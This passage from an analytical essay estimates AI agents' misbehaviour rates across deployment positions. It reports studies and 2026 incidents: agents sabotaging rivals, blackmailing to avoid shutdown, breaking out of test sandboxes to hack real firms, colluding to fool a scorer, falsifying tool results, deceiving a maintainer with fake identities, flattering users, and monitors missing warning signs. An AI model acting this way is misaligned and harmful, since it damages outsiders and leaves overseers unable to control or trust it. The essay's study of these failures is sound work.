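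Its prompts are also misuse requests, often with a jailbreak attached, so they test whether a model complies when a user wants something forbidden. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data was working for an honest user on a legitimate task. A model could be good at refusing misuse requests and still be careless when doing legitimate work.

Under a neutral system prompt, Claude avoided forbidden tool calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. Claude's rate was high mainly because it called no tool at all in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. A deployer therefore shouldn't count on Claude's 80% rate for tasks that need constant tool use.

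Subject matter also made a difference, which gives some support to domain rankings. Averaged over the models, 56% of employment runs and 20% of education runs had no forbidden call. But few people would rank education as the most dangerous subject, so a ranking by severity would have been a poor predictor of p here.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) add the missing chat condition. They wrote 2,304 prompts in matched sets of three: one for plain chat, one with tools and ordinary wording, and one with tools and added pressure. Among the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, they counted how many led to an unsafe tool call in the matching run with tools. With ordinary wording, the share ranged from 10% to 52% across five open-weight models.

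Chat behaviour poorly predicted which models would do badly with tools. Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B each refused about three quarters of harmful requests in chat. With tools, Qwen made unsafe calls on 52% of the requests it had refused in chat, and Llama on 23%. Command R 7B refused less often than either in chat but had the lowest figure with tools, at 10%. This was again because it rarely used tools. It called one on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

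The study also measured activation along an internal direction that earlier research had associated with refusing. This activation was weaker in four of the five models when the prompt came with tools, and in all five, weaker activation predicted an unsafe call. When a prompt that led to an unsafe call was compared with one that did not, activation was weaker for the unsafe one 76% to 86% of the time. But when the experimenters restored activation to its level in chat, most unsafe calls remained in four of the models. The others disappeared mainly because the model stopped calling tools, rather than because it made safer calls.

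Gupta and colleagues concede that they changed the wording of the prompts as well as the availability of tools. Their chat prompts never mention tools, while the others name specific ones, so the difference could come from either change. The models also only generated tool calls, which were never executed. The study is still the best evidence here that models that refuse a request in chat often don't refuse a matching request with tools.

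### Technical permission and assignment

An experimenter can also keep the tools fixed and vary something else about the model's position. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) distinguishes technical permission, which means that the platform will not stop an action, from assignment, which means that somebody gave the agent that work. A violation is an action that changes something and that the platform permits but the agent's instructions do not assign. For example, an engineer whose production access allows them to restart another team's service commits a violation by doing so without being asked. Companies can't easily limit permissions to assigned work, because they grant permissions by role and assignments can change from hour to hour.

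In the main experiment, two agents running the same model each prepare a software release on shared machines before a deadline. Each is technically able to cancel the other's jobs, but its written assignment covers only its own. If S is an agent's score, the competitive version of the task pays

R = 50 + (S_own − S_rival) / 2

so cutting the rival's score from 100 to 0 is worth 50 points. The independent version pays each agent for its own result. Kanchi also varied whether the agent's list of options included actions on the rival's jobs, and whether the list stated what those actions would achieve. The tool for carrying them out was available throughout. The table gives the number of runs, out of 52, in which an agent interfered with its rival.

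| Reward | Actions on the rival's jobs | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Listed with payoff | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | Listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Listed with payoff | 18 | 52 | 48 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from never interfering to always interfering, with the same tools and permissions. An auditor listing what the agent could do would have written the same list in both cases. Deployment position therefore has to include how the software presents the options and what the deployer rewards, at least when someone estimates p.

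A model can interfere even without the listing. In a smaller test with a queue of security incidents, GLM-5 did so in one run out of ten, although the paper's text says that no model did. In the release task, a simulation with optimal play found an honest way to succeed, but no agent that started behind ever finished its own release. The temptation to interfere may therefore have been stronger than in a contest the agent could visibly win.

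Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, interfered in none of 100 runs. That total includes many runs in easier conditions where some of the older models also never interfered. In the hardest version of the incident queue, each newer model interfered in 0 of 10 runs, compared with 9 of 10 for Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5. This is a large improvement, though ten runs without interference are compatible with a true rate as high as 26%. Opus 5.5 also showed signs of detecting that it was in a test.

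The newer models' reasons for declining may matter more than how often they declined. In about 88% of refusals, the models cited harm or fairness to the other agent, and in only about 28% did they cite whose work it was (some refusals gave both reasons). A model that declines to sabotage another agent's work because it would be harmful or unfair may still tidy up that agent's files when it sees no harm in doing so.

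Kanchi then enforced the assignment with software that refused any action on a resource outside D. In a version of the incident queue that both agents could win, interference by Sonnet 4.5 fell from 27 runs in 40 to none, and its rival's missed deadlines fell from 15 to none. Neither this software nor a second defence, in which another model judged each call, could detect an agent that exaggerated the urgency of its own incident to take the rival's place. That action is permitted and concerns the agent's own work. In one run under the second defence, it still made the rival miss its deadline. A check on assignment can therefore raise c for actions on resources outside D without changing it for exaggerated urgency.

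How tools are presented can also lower p. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models a choice between ordinary tools and more powerful ones that could do the same job. To correct the manager listed for an employee, for example, an agent could use the normal personnel form or write directly to the company database. The ordinary tools failed once with a temporary error before they worked. Labeling each tool with its privilege level reduced the share of cases in which a model chose a powerful tool too early by up to 19.3 percentage points. A label about response times, in the same format, didn't help.

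On most models, the labels alone mainly delayed the switch to a powerful tool until each ordinary tool had failed once. Combining the labels with an instruction to prefer the least privilege raised the share of tasks that the best-performing model finished without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. That is a useful gain for a line of text, but the model still failed to do this on nearly half of the tasks.

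AuthorizationBench is the broadest test of more recent models on everyday work. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) turned 44 documented cases of agents overstepping their instructions into its 286 tasks. In one, a user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum, and the agent posts the user's code there. The test environment allows both authorized and unauthorized actions. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs.

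Zhang and colleagues built their tasks from situations in which agents had already gone wrong, so their suggestion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one such overstep goes too far. The comparisons within the benchmark are more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs in two harnesses (the software that runs an agent's loop and supplies its tools) and in 19% in a third. More reasoning effort made no overall difference. On matched tasks, the overstep rate was 23.5% under ordinary pressures and 17.6% under malicious instructions planted in the agents' surroundings, so a developer that tests only against attackers will miss much of the problem.

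Agents overstepped at a rate of 17.9% when the overstep did direct harm to safety or privacy and 20.8% when it did not, a difference that was not significant overall. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The experimenters did not assign agents to consult the user, so the lower rate may reflect easier tasks or more careful runs rather than the effect of consulting.

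### What carries over from chat

Safety training is one likely reason models behave differently in chat and with tools. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all of the safety training consisted of conversations without tools. This had been enough for models that people used mainly in chat. But in fictional tests where Claude acted as an agent, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown. The researchers attribute this mainly to gaps in the safety training, which left Claude to fall back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including stories about badly behaved AIs.

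Yet training in chat can change behaviour with tools. The same researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. None of these conversations involved tools, and the user, not the model, had to act. This training reduced misbehaviour in the agentic tests to about zero. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining temptations much like those in the tests only reduced it from 22% to 15%. Adding explanations of why the AI declined brought it to about 3%. Adding descriptions of tools to the chat exercises also helped, even though the model did not need them.

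So the effects of chat training can carry over to tool use, and the content of the training seems to matter a good deal. But a model that does well on one agentic test may still misbehave elsewhere, just as a model that does well in chat may. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone after training on scenarios similar to the blackmail tests, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training. The same model interfered with its rival in all 52 runs of Kanchi's hardest condition. After substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, Anthropic tested a wider range of simulated deployments and found new kinds of concerning behaviour.

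*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that deployment hardly matters. Gringras tested six models on four sets of safety questions and scored 60,112 answers. Each model answered directly and inside three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work into steps or divide it among several copies. Two scaffolds lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 percentage points. The third, which breaks a question into parts and merges the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points. The type of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of question set.

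These averages combine large changes in opposite directions. On the same questions about sycophancy, the third scaffold lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. Part of the scaffold's effect comes from measurement, because it removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions before passing them on. More importantly for a deployer, the models only answered questions. A scaffold may well have little effect on most models, on average, when their output remains an answer. The studies with forbidden calls cover what happens when the output becomes an action.

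### Measuring the expression rate in position

The formula for expected harm therefore needs a p measured in the position being assessed. For the invented production agent, a rate of 0.001 gave an expected harm of $500,000. If the developer measured that rate in chat and the agent guesses ten times as often with live tools, the expected harm is actually $5 million. A low p in chat doesn't carry over to tool use, and Llama 4's better score inside a scaffold suggests that a high p may not either.

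A model can also show zero violations in a test when its true violation rate is above zero. If that rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. An evaluator who wants to show with 95% confidence that p is below 0.001 therefore needs about 3,000 clean runs in the relevant position. The results of 0 out of 52 in Kanchi's experiment are consistent with a rate of nearly 6%, at which the production agent would lapse almost 600 times in 10,000 occasions.

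A model's rate of misbehaviour can change with its position even if its disposition stays the same. A glass is equally fragile over stone and carpet, but it breaks more often when dropped on stone. Sonnet 4.5 may have had a constant tendency to take profitable options presented by the software, and shown it only when the software presented one. A disposition can be stable in this sense if an evaluator can use a model's behaviour in some positions to predict how often it will misbehave in others. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used results from one benchmark to make such predictions for new tasks. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, chat refusal rates didn't correctly predict even the models' ranking once they had tools.

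Good evidence of a stable disposition would come from giving one model the same tasks in several positions and changing one feature at a time, such as the tools, the list of options or the harness. The evaluators would count attempts as well as completed violations, and report separately on runs where the model used its tools, so that inactivity isn't counted as restraint. They would also need to state in advance how much variation they would accept. Gringras set a margin of two percentage points, which is reasonable for a sycophancy score but too wide for an agent that guesses once in a thousand occasions, because it is twenty times that rate.

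The tasks should include some that look nothing like the model's training and some in which overstepping does no obvious harm. If a model kept to its assignment on those tasks too, at about the same rate with tools as without, a deployer would have some reason to expect a rate measured in one deployment position to hold in another.

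## Test agents that reached real organisations in 2026

The forbidden transfers in the simulated bank moved no real money. In 2026, however, agents from several developers reached systems outside their tests and acted as they would have inside them. Guessing a password is a step in a hacking exercise if the company is invented but a break-in if it is real, even when the model, command and reasoning are identical.

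Several of these tests were capture-the-flag challenges. The tester describes a fictional company, hides some secret text (the flag) on one of its machines and tells the agent to break in and fetch it. Testers often switch off the filters that stop customers from hacking with a model, to find out what the model could do without them.

### Tests with the network left open

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its model Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where it could look for the flag. But the network was open. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, the Israeli firm that ran the tests. TechRepublic's *AI Security Test Targeted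 Real Companies After a Naming Error* reports Irregular's account that the models had "permitted internet access" and exceeded the intended scope. The two companies seem to disagree about whether anyone meant the network to be open, but neither intended the agents to attack real businesses.

In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and instead attacked a real company whose web domain matched the target's name. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the system was real. It carried on each time, twice reasoning that the company must be part of the exercise.

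In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, expecting the fictional company's machines to install it. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. Early in the run, Mythos had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, and never reconsidered.

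In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the machine as unrelated to the exercise.

Six runs in 141,006 is about 0.004%, but the expression rate should count only runs in which the network was actually open and a real company was within easy reach. Anthropic reviewed runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and doesn't say how many met both conditions. If only a few dozen did, the expression rate was thousands of times higher than 0.004%.

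Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May, also during tests at Irregular. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* draws on a *Wall Street Journal* report that Google confirmed. It says that Gemini guessed a password at one company, which had the same name as the fictional target. In the other two cases, Gemini searched the web for the target's name and found other companies' credentials in public repositories. Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests* instead says that all three companies shared a name with a fictional target.

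Google's vice-president of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said that the model mistook the sites for part of the test and stopped in all three cases. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google therefore denies that the model acted against its training. Stopping limited the harm, but Gemini had already logged in to systems it had no right to enter.

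Semafor reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations in tests at Irregular. Meta said its case involved neither an escape from a secure environment nor an advanced attack.

If the agent had guessed the same password in a sealed test network, h would have been zero, and the tester might have recorded the guess as a success.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) describes the incident in a technical report. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. They ran on isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access and no permission to communicate, but they could install software through an OpenAI-hosted package service that was connected to the internet.

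The agents found flaws in the package service, some of them previously unknown, and used the service to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. Between 11 and 13 July, they used further flaws and credentials that people had accidentally exposed online to enter Hugging Face's production systems. They ran code on dozens of servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts for METR, which evaluates AI models. About 1,200 agents had used the improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of those involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

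Each agent had instructions to use one specified vulnerability and a warning that any other approach would fail. The agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. They joined the attack mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They had already found a way to compute the correct flag without doing the task, but believed that the scorer would check how they had got it. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so any of these agents could have cheated successfully without attacking Hugging Face.

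Many of the tasks had no honest solution. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved.

Contact with other agents also mattered. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tests. Assuming there were at least 20,000, at most about 6% used the board. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack, over 90% joined the attack. Part of this difference comes from selection, because agents usually found the board while looking for a way to cheat. Persuasion may also have contributed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, then went ahead when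 another agent posted "GO". Other agents refused to take part.

The message counts are more reliable than the accounts of the agents' motives. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, for much of the reading, and say they might not have noticed if it had misled them. They could not query the research model at all. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents had also deliberately falsified tool results, although the cases the investigators found were small and obvious experiments.

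OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario", produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, long persistence and messages from other agents. Two cases in its own report cast doubt on how rare those conditions are. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet from files it couldn't open because it had no internet access. It tried and failed to break through the package service to fetch them. Five days later, another agent needed a missing protein database file and searched Hugging Face for it, using a stranger's access token it had found online.

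Neither agent had been told to hack anything. This makes their behaviour more relevant to ordinary deployments than most of what happened in ExploitGym, because people give agents spreadsheets with broken links every day.

### AISI's 122 runs

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before and after release. In July it gave agents internet access so they could download tools for a hacking exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

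In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

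Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but that figure describes none of the models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. This leaves the following rates:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

With so few runs, the true rate for Mythos 5 in this exercise could plausibly be from 11% to 35%. That range assumes the runs were independent, but they weren't entirely, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The count of 19 actions is even less useful, since most were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

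The setup of the exercise also raised the rate. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that detect and block hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond its task. Nobody had told the agents to keep off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. But AISI reports that agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

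These conditions change more than one factor in the expected-harm formula for ordinary use. Classifiers should raise the catch rate, c. Anthropic says its standard safeguards would have blocked what Claude did at Irregular, and Wijk and colleagues think OpenAI's classifiers would probably have stopped many of the actions against Hugging Face. Ordinary deployments also change the expression rate, p. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model in ExploitGym compromised infrastructure outside the task. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get.

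That is an example of a model's position changing p, and the effect is larger than most of those found in the laboratory. But the result is preliminary and comes from the company whose agents caused the damage, and "could" may mean the best case. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the drop to ChatGPT's production set-up in one place and to that of Codex, its coding agent, in another.

As an illustration, applying the same reduction to AISI's pooled 8% would lower the rate to about one run in 1,200. A company that ran 10,000 equally difficult tasks a month could still expect about eight oversteps. Real customers mostly set easier tasks, which should lower the number. But a filter built to detect hacking may not trigger on a spreadsheet task until the agent is already looking for a way around a blocked link.

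AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts. Its runs show that Mythos 5 did this repeatedly in at least one position, without anyone prompting it to. They don't provide an estimate of how often it would happen in ordinary use, or a reliable upper limit on that rate.

### Affordances given, left open and taken

The agents in these tests got internet access in three ways. AISI gave it to them deliberately. At Irregular, according to Anthropic, nobody intended the agents to have access, but nothing blocked it. OpenAI's agents got access by getting past barriers the company had put there to stop them.

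| Tests | Internet access | Actions against outsiders | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Left open | From April | Anthropic identified the incidents on 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July |
| Google | Left open | May | Irregular told developers in late July; Google confirmed the case publicly on 18 September |
| OpenAI | Taken | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July; OpenAI linked it to its agents on 20 July |
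| AISI | Given | 25–28 July | AISI's security team noticed on 28 July and stopped the runs within an hour |

These labels apply to single affordances, and one run can involve several kinds. Claude used a network that people had left open, then exploited weak passwords to take a company's data. AISI's agent was given internet access but used an anonymity network to get around restrictions on GitHub, which hosted the open-source project. The PocketOS agent found the token in a file, so the token was closer to an affordance left open than to one taken by force.

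Deployers can find the affordances they have left open only by searching for them, and Anthropic says that it and Irregular should have done so before the tests began. The affordances an agent might take for itself depend on how capable it is, so no list drawn up in advance is reliable, which is a serious difficulty for any assessment based on deployment position. Even access that a deployer grants deliberately can become riskier without any change to the settings. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and concedes that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

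The dates matter because a break-in is harder to undo than a deletion. Railway could restore PocketOS's volume, but nobody can recall a copied database. The victim can only change its passwords and warn the people affected, and it won't know to do either until somebody tells it. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything, although the earliest incidents dated from April and Claude had used only basic techniques. Google says it made sure that the three companies in its case knew but, on the grounds that its safety measures had worked, it did not announce the incidents until a newspaper reported them. That reasoning overlooks the exposed credentials that the companies still had to replace after the model decided to stop.

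Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, before the breach, OpenAI missed or failed to act on signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This may overstate how well the system works, since OpenAI improved its monitors after learning of the breach.

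### Failed containment or a disposition?

Anthropic describes its incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On this reading, the agents did what the testers asked, and the testers failed to contain them. If so, the incidents are weak evidence of what the models would do elsewhere, and the remedy is to close the network. Irregular has since done so for all the models it tests.

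The competing explanation is that the models tend to treat limits as obstacles to finishing a task. The security writer Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026). If so, a closed network would stop an agent only until it found another gap.

The best evidence of why the agents crossed the limit is what they did once they knew where it was. An agent that crossed it only because of a false belief should stop when that belief is corrected. Google says Gemini stopped, and Anthropic's unreleased research model also stopped. Opus 4.7 didn't stop in any of its four runs, even though it had recognised that the company was real. Mythos 5 is harder to classify because it recognised that the package would be a real attack if the internet was real, then accepted weak evidence that the internet wasn't real. Anthropic concedes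 that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed.

A false belief explains much less of the agents' behaviour at OpenAI. The instructions limited the method, the barriers to the internet were in place, and agents wrote before joining the attack that it was outside their task. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who worked on the company's own investigation, saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That is evidence against malice but not against the disposition, since an agent can ignore a limit simply to finish its task.

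OpenAI also found a likely source of the behaviour in training. In one training task, an agent had to set a particular time on a social media post, but the interface didn't allow it. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. The rate of such probing rose over a training run that contributed to the research model. Anthropic has published no comparable finding about the training of its three models.

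AISI's runs are hard to explain by failed containment alone, because the agents had internet access by design and deceived people even though their isolated environment held. The runs are also hard to explain by a broad disposition in Mythos 5 to treat every limit as an obstacle. Such a disposition should have led it to attack the environment early on, but no agent tried to break out or attack AISI's own systems.

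Most of OpenAI's agents never joined the message board, and some that found it left without taking part. These facts, together with the hundredfold drop under production conditions, suggest a narrower disposition, in which an agent whose permitted routes fail keeps looking for others and gives too little weight to whether it may use them. Impossible tasks, large reasoning budgets and other agents doing the same all make this disposition more likely to show. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. These incidents don't show how often such failures happen, but a single faulty test network is unlikely to explain them all.

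Containment failure explains most of the Google case and much of Anthropic's, while the Hugging Face attack required both a disposition in the model and flaws in the barriers. Newer models alone may not solve the problem. Anthropic cautiously notes that its most recent model behaved best of the three, though each faced a different scenario. But OpenAI's persistent research model was also new, and it drove the most damaging incident of the year.

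The readings also differ on how much a clear instruction would help. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had said which systems were in scope. That is plausible for a model that thought it was following orders, and it would be easy to test. But ExploitGym's instructions allowed only one method, and about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face anyway.

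## Models that advise governments and armed forces

OpenAI's agents needed a route to the internet, exposed credentials and flaws in other people's software to break into Hugging Face. A model that drafts papers for a defence minister could influence military action without any of these. If a paper recommends sending ships and the minister follows the recommendation, as the employee at Meta followed the agent's advice, the result is the same as if the model could give the order itself.

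In such a position the reader's authority takes the place of tools. The harm also depends on uptake, which is the share of the model's advice that the reader acts on. If w is the share of wrong advice that the reader follows, and r is the share of the resulting decisions that someone reverses before they do harm, then the share of bad outputs that get through is

1 − c = w(1 − r)

Suppose an official follows a fifth of a model's wrong recommendations. If the official writes tax guidance, which a government can withdraw within a week, and colleagues correct nine in ten of the bad decisions, 2% of the model's errors have lasting effects. If the decisions are about military force and nobody can reverse them, 20% do. A government cannot recall a missile, and a rival that has mobilised in response to a threat may not stand down when told the threat was a mistake. Secrecy and haste also tend to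 increase the share of wrong recommendations that officials follow, because fewer people see the advice before the decision.

### Flattery in ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it flattered people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on 24 and 25 April and knew by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses "sycophancy" for any such single-minded pursuit of human approval.

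During training, OpenAI rewards a model for responses that score well on several signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, and it sided with the users, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

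Those users were a poor check because they were the ones being flattered. Users can look up a film date and find the error, but they have little reason to complain when told that their business plan is brilliant. Flattery therefore reduces the chance that it will be caught, much as the false reports at Replit did.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so many people were exposed to the model's excessive praise. A few may have come to serious harm, but most could ignore the praise. Restoring the old model stopped new cases within days, but it did not help anyone who had already quit a job on the model's advice.

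### The same flattery in a ministry

Suppose a defence minister thinks that a neighbouring country's military exercise is a bluff, and asks the same model to summarise the overnight intelligence on "this latest posturing". The wording reveals which answer the minister would like. If the system remembers earlier conversations, those may reveal it even without the hint, and OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

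The model begins its summary with the reports that fit the minister's view. It changes a source's "possible" to "likely" and puts a report of field hospitals near the border on the last page. An analyst who checks the summary sentence by sentence may find nothing plainly false. The minister takes the summary as independent confirmation and asks the next question with more confidence, which gives the model a stronger hint about what the minister believes.

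The damage to the minister's judgement can be calculated. Say the minister is 60% sure that the exercise is a bluff. An honest summary would support this view 80% of the time if it is a bluff and 20% of the time if it isn't. After reading a supportive summary, the minister should be

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 86%

sure. Now suppose that, when the reports point the other way, the model writes a supportive summary anyway half the time. Supportive summaries then appear 90% of the time if the exercise is a bluff and 60% of the time if it isn't, so reading one justifies only

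(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 69%

A minister who doesn't know about the flattery will still feel 86% sure. If the exercise is preparation for an attack, the chance that the summary contains a warning has fallen from 80% to 40%.

A second opinion helps only if it is independent. If the minister starts out 60% confident, three supportive summaries that are honest and independent would justify 99% confidence. But if the summaries come from three departments that share the minister's view and all consult a model that always flatters, the minister's confidence should stay at 60%.

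A policy options paper gives the model more ways to flatter a minister, because the model also helps choose the options. If the minister openly favours sanctions, the model can place them between two options that nobody would pick, such as doing nothing and a naval blockade. It can use low published estimates for the cost of sanctions and high ones for the alternatives, and shorten the finance ministry's objection to a single clause. Each of these choices is defensible on its own. The minister picks sanctions, as they would have anyway, but now has a document showing that the government weighed the alternatives, and officials may rely on it for years.

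Human officials flatter ministers too, including officials who passed every vetting check. The main difference with a model is that the same tendency can appear in every department at once. But a government can also test a model in a way it can't test an official, by giving it the same intelligence hundreds of times with requests that imply opposite views and measuring how much the summaries differ.

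### A leaning towards escalation

A tendency to recommend force would matter much more in a model that advises a government or an army than in a chatbot that helps somebody plot a war novel. Researchers have looked for this tendency mostly by putting models in charge of simulated crises. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), had language models act for rival nations, with ten simulations per model and each action scored by how escalatory it was. Several models escalated, but these models, such as Claude 2, are long out of date, and the study matters mainly because later studies followed its approach.

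Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, asked models for recommendations instead, which is closer to what an adviser does. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. Experts wrote 400 scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, and the team varied the countries in them to make 66,473 questions. In the escalation questions, the model chooses between two or three courses of action for a state. The most forceful options include attacks, blockades and declarations of war. When there are three options, the middle one is a threat, a show of force or a cyber operation.

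Of the seven models, Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All seven also showed some bias by country, often recommending less escalation and intervention for China and Russia than for the United States and the United Kingdom. A ministry in London could therefore get more forceful advice than one in Beijing from the same model on the same question. In this case, the expression rate depends on the client, which is part of the model's position.

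Jensen and colleagues stress that their questions have no correct answers. Force is sometimes the right choice, so a high escalation score doesn't measure how often a model is wrong. A ministry still needs to know whether its adviser leans toward or away from force, just as it would with a human adviser. But these models date from 2024, and the ranking doesn't show how their successors would compare.

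### Payne's nuclear crises

The most detailed simulations so far are in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They picked from 30 options, described without numbers, that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the software occasionally replaced a side's choice with a more violent one and told only that side.

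The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level or went beyond it.

| Model | Nuclear alerts or posturing | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games, but that figure includes alerts and posturing, not just strikes. The accident rule caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, after the model had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

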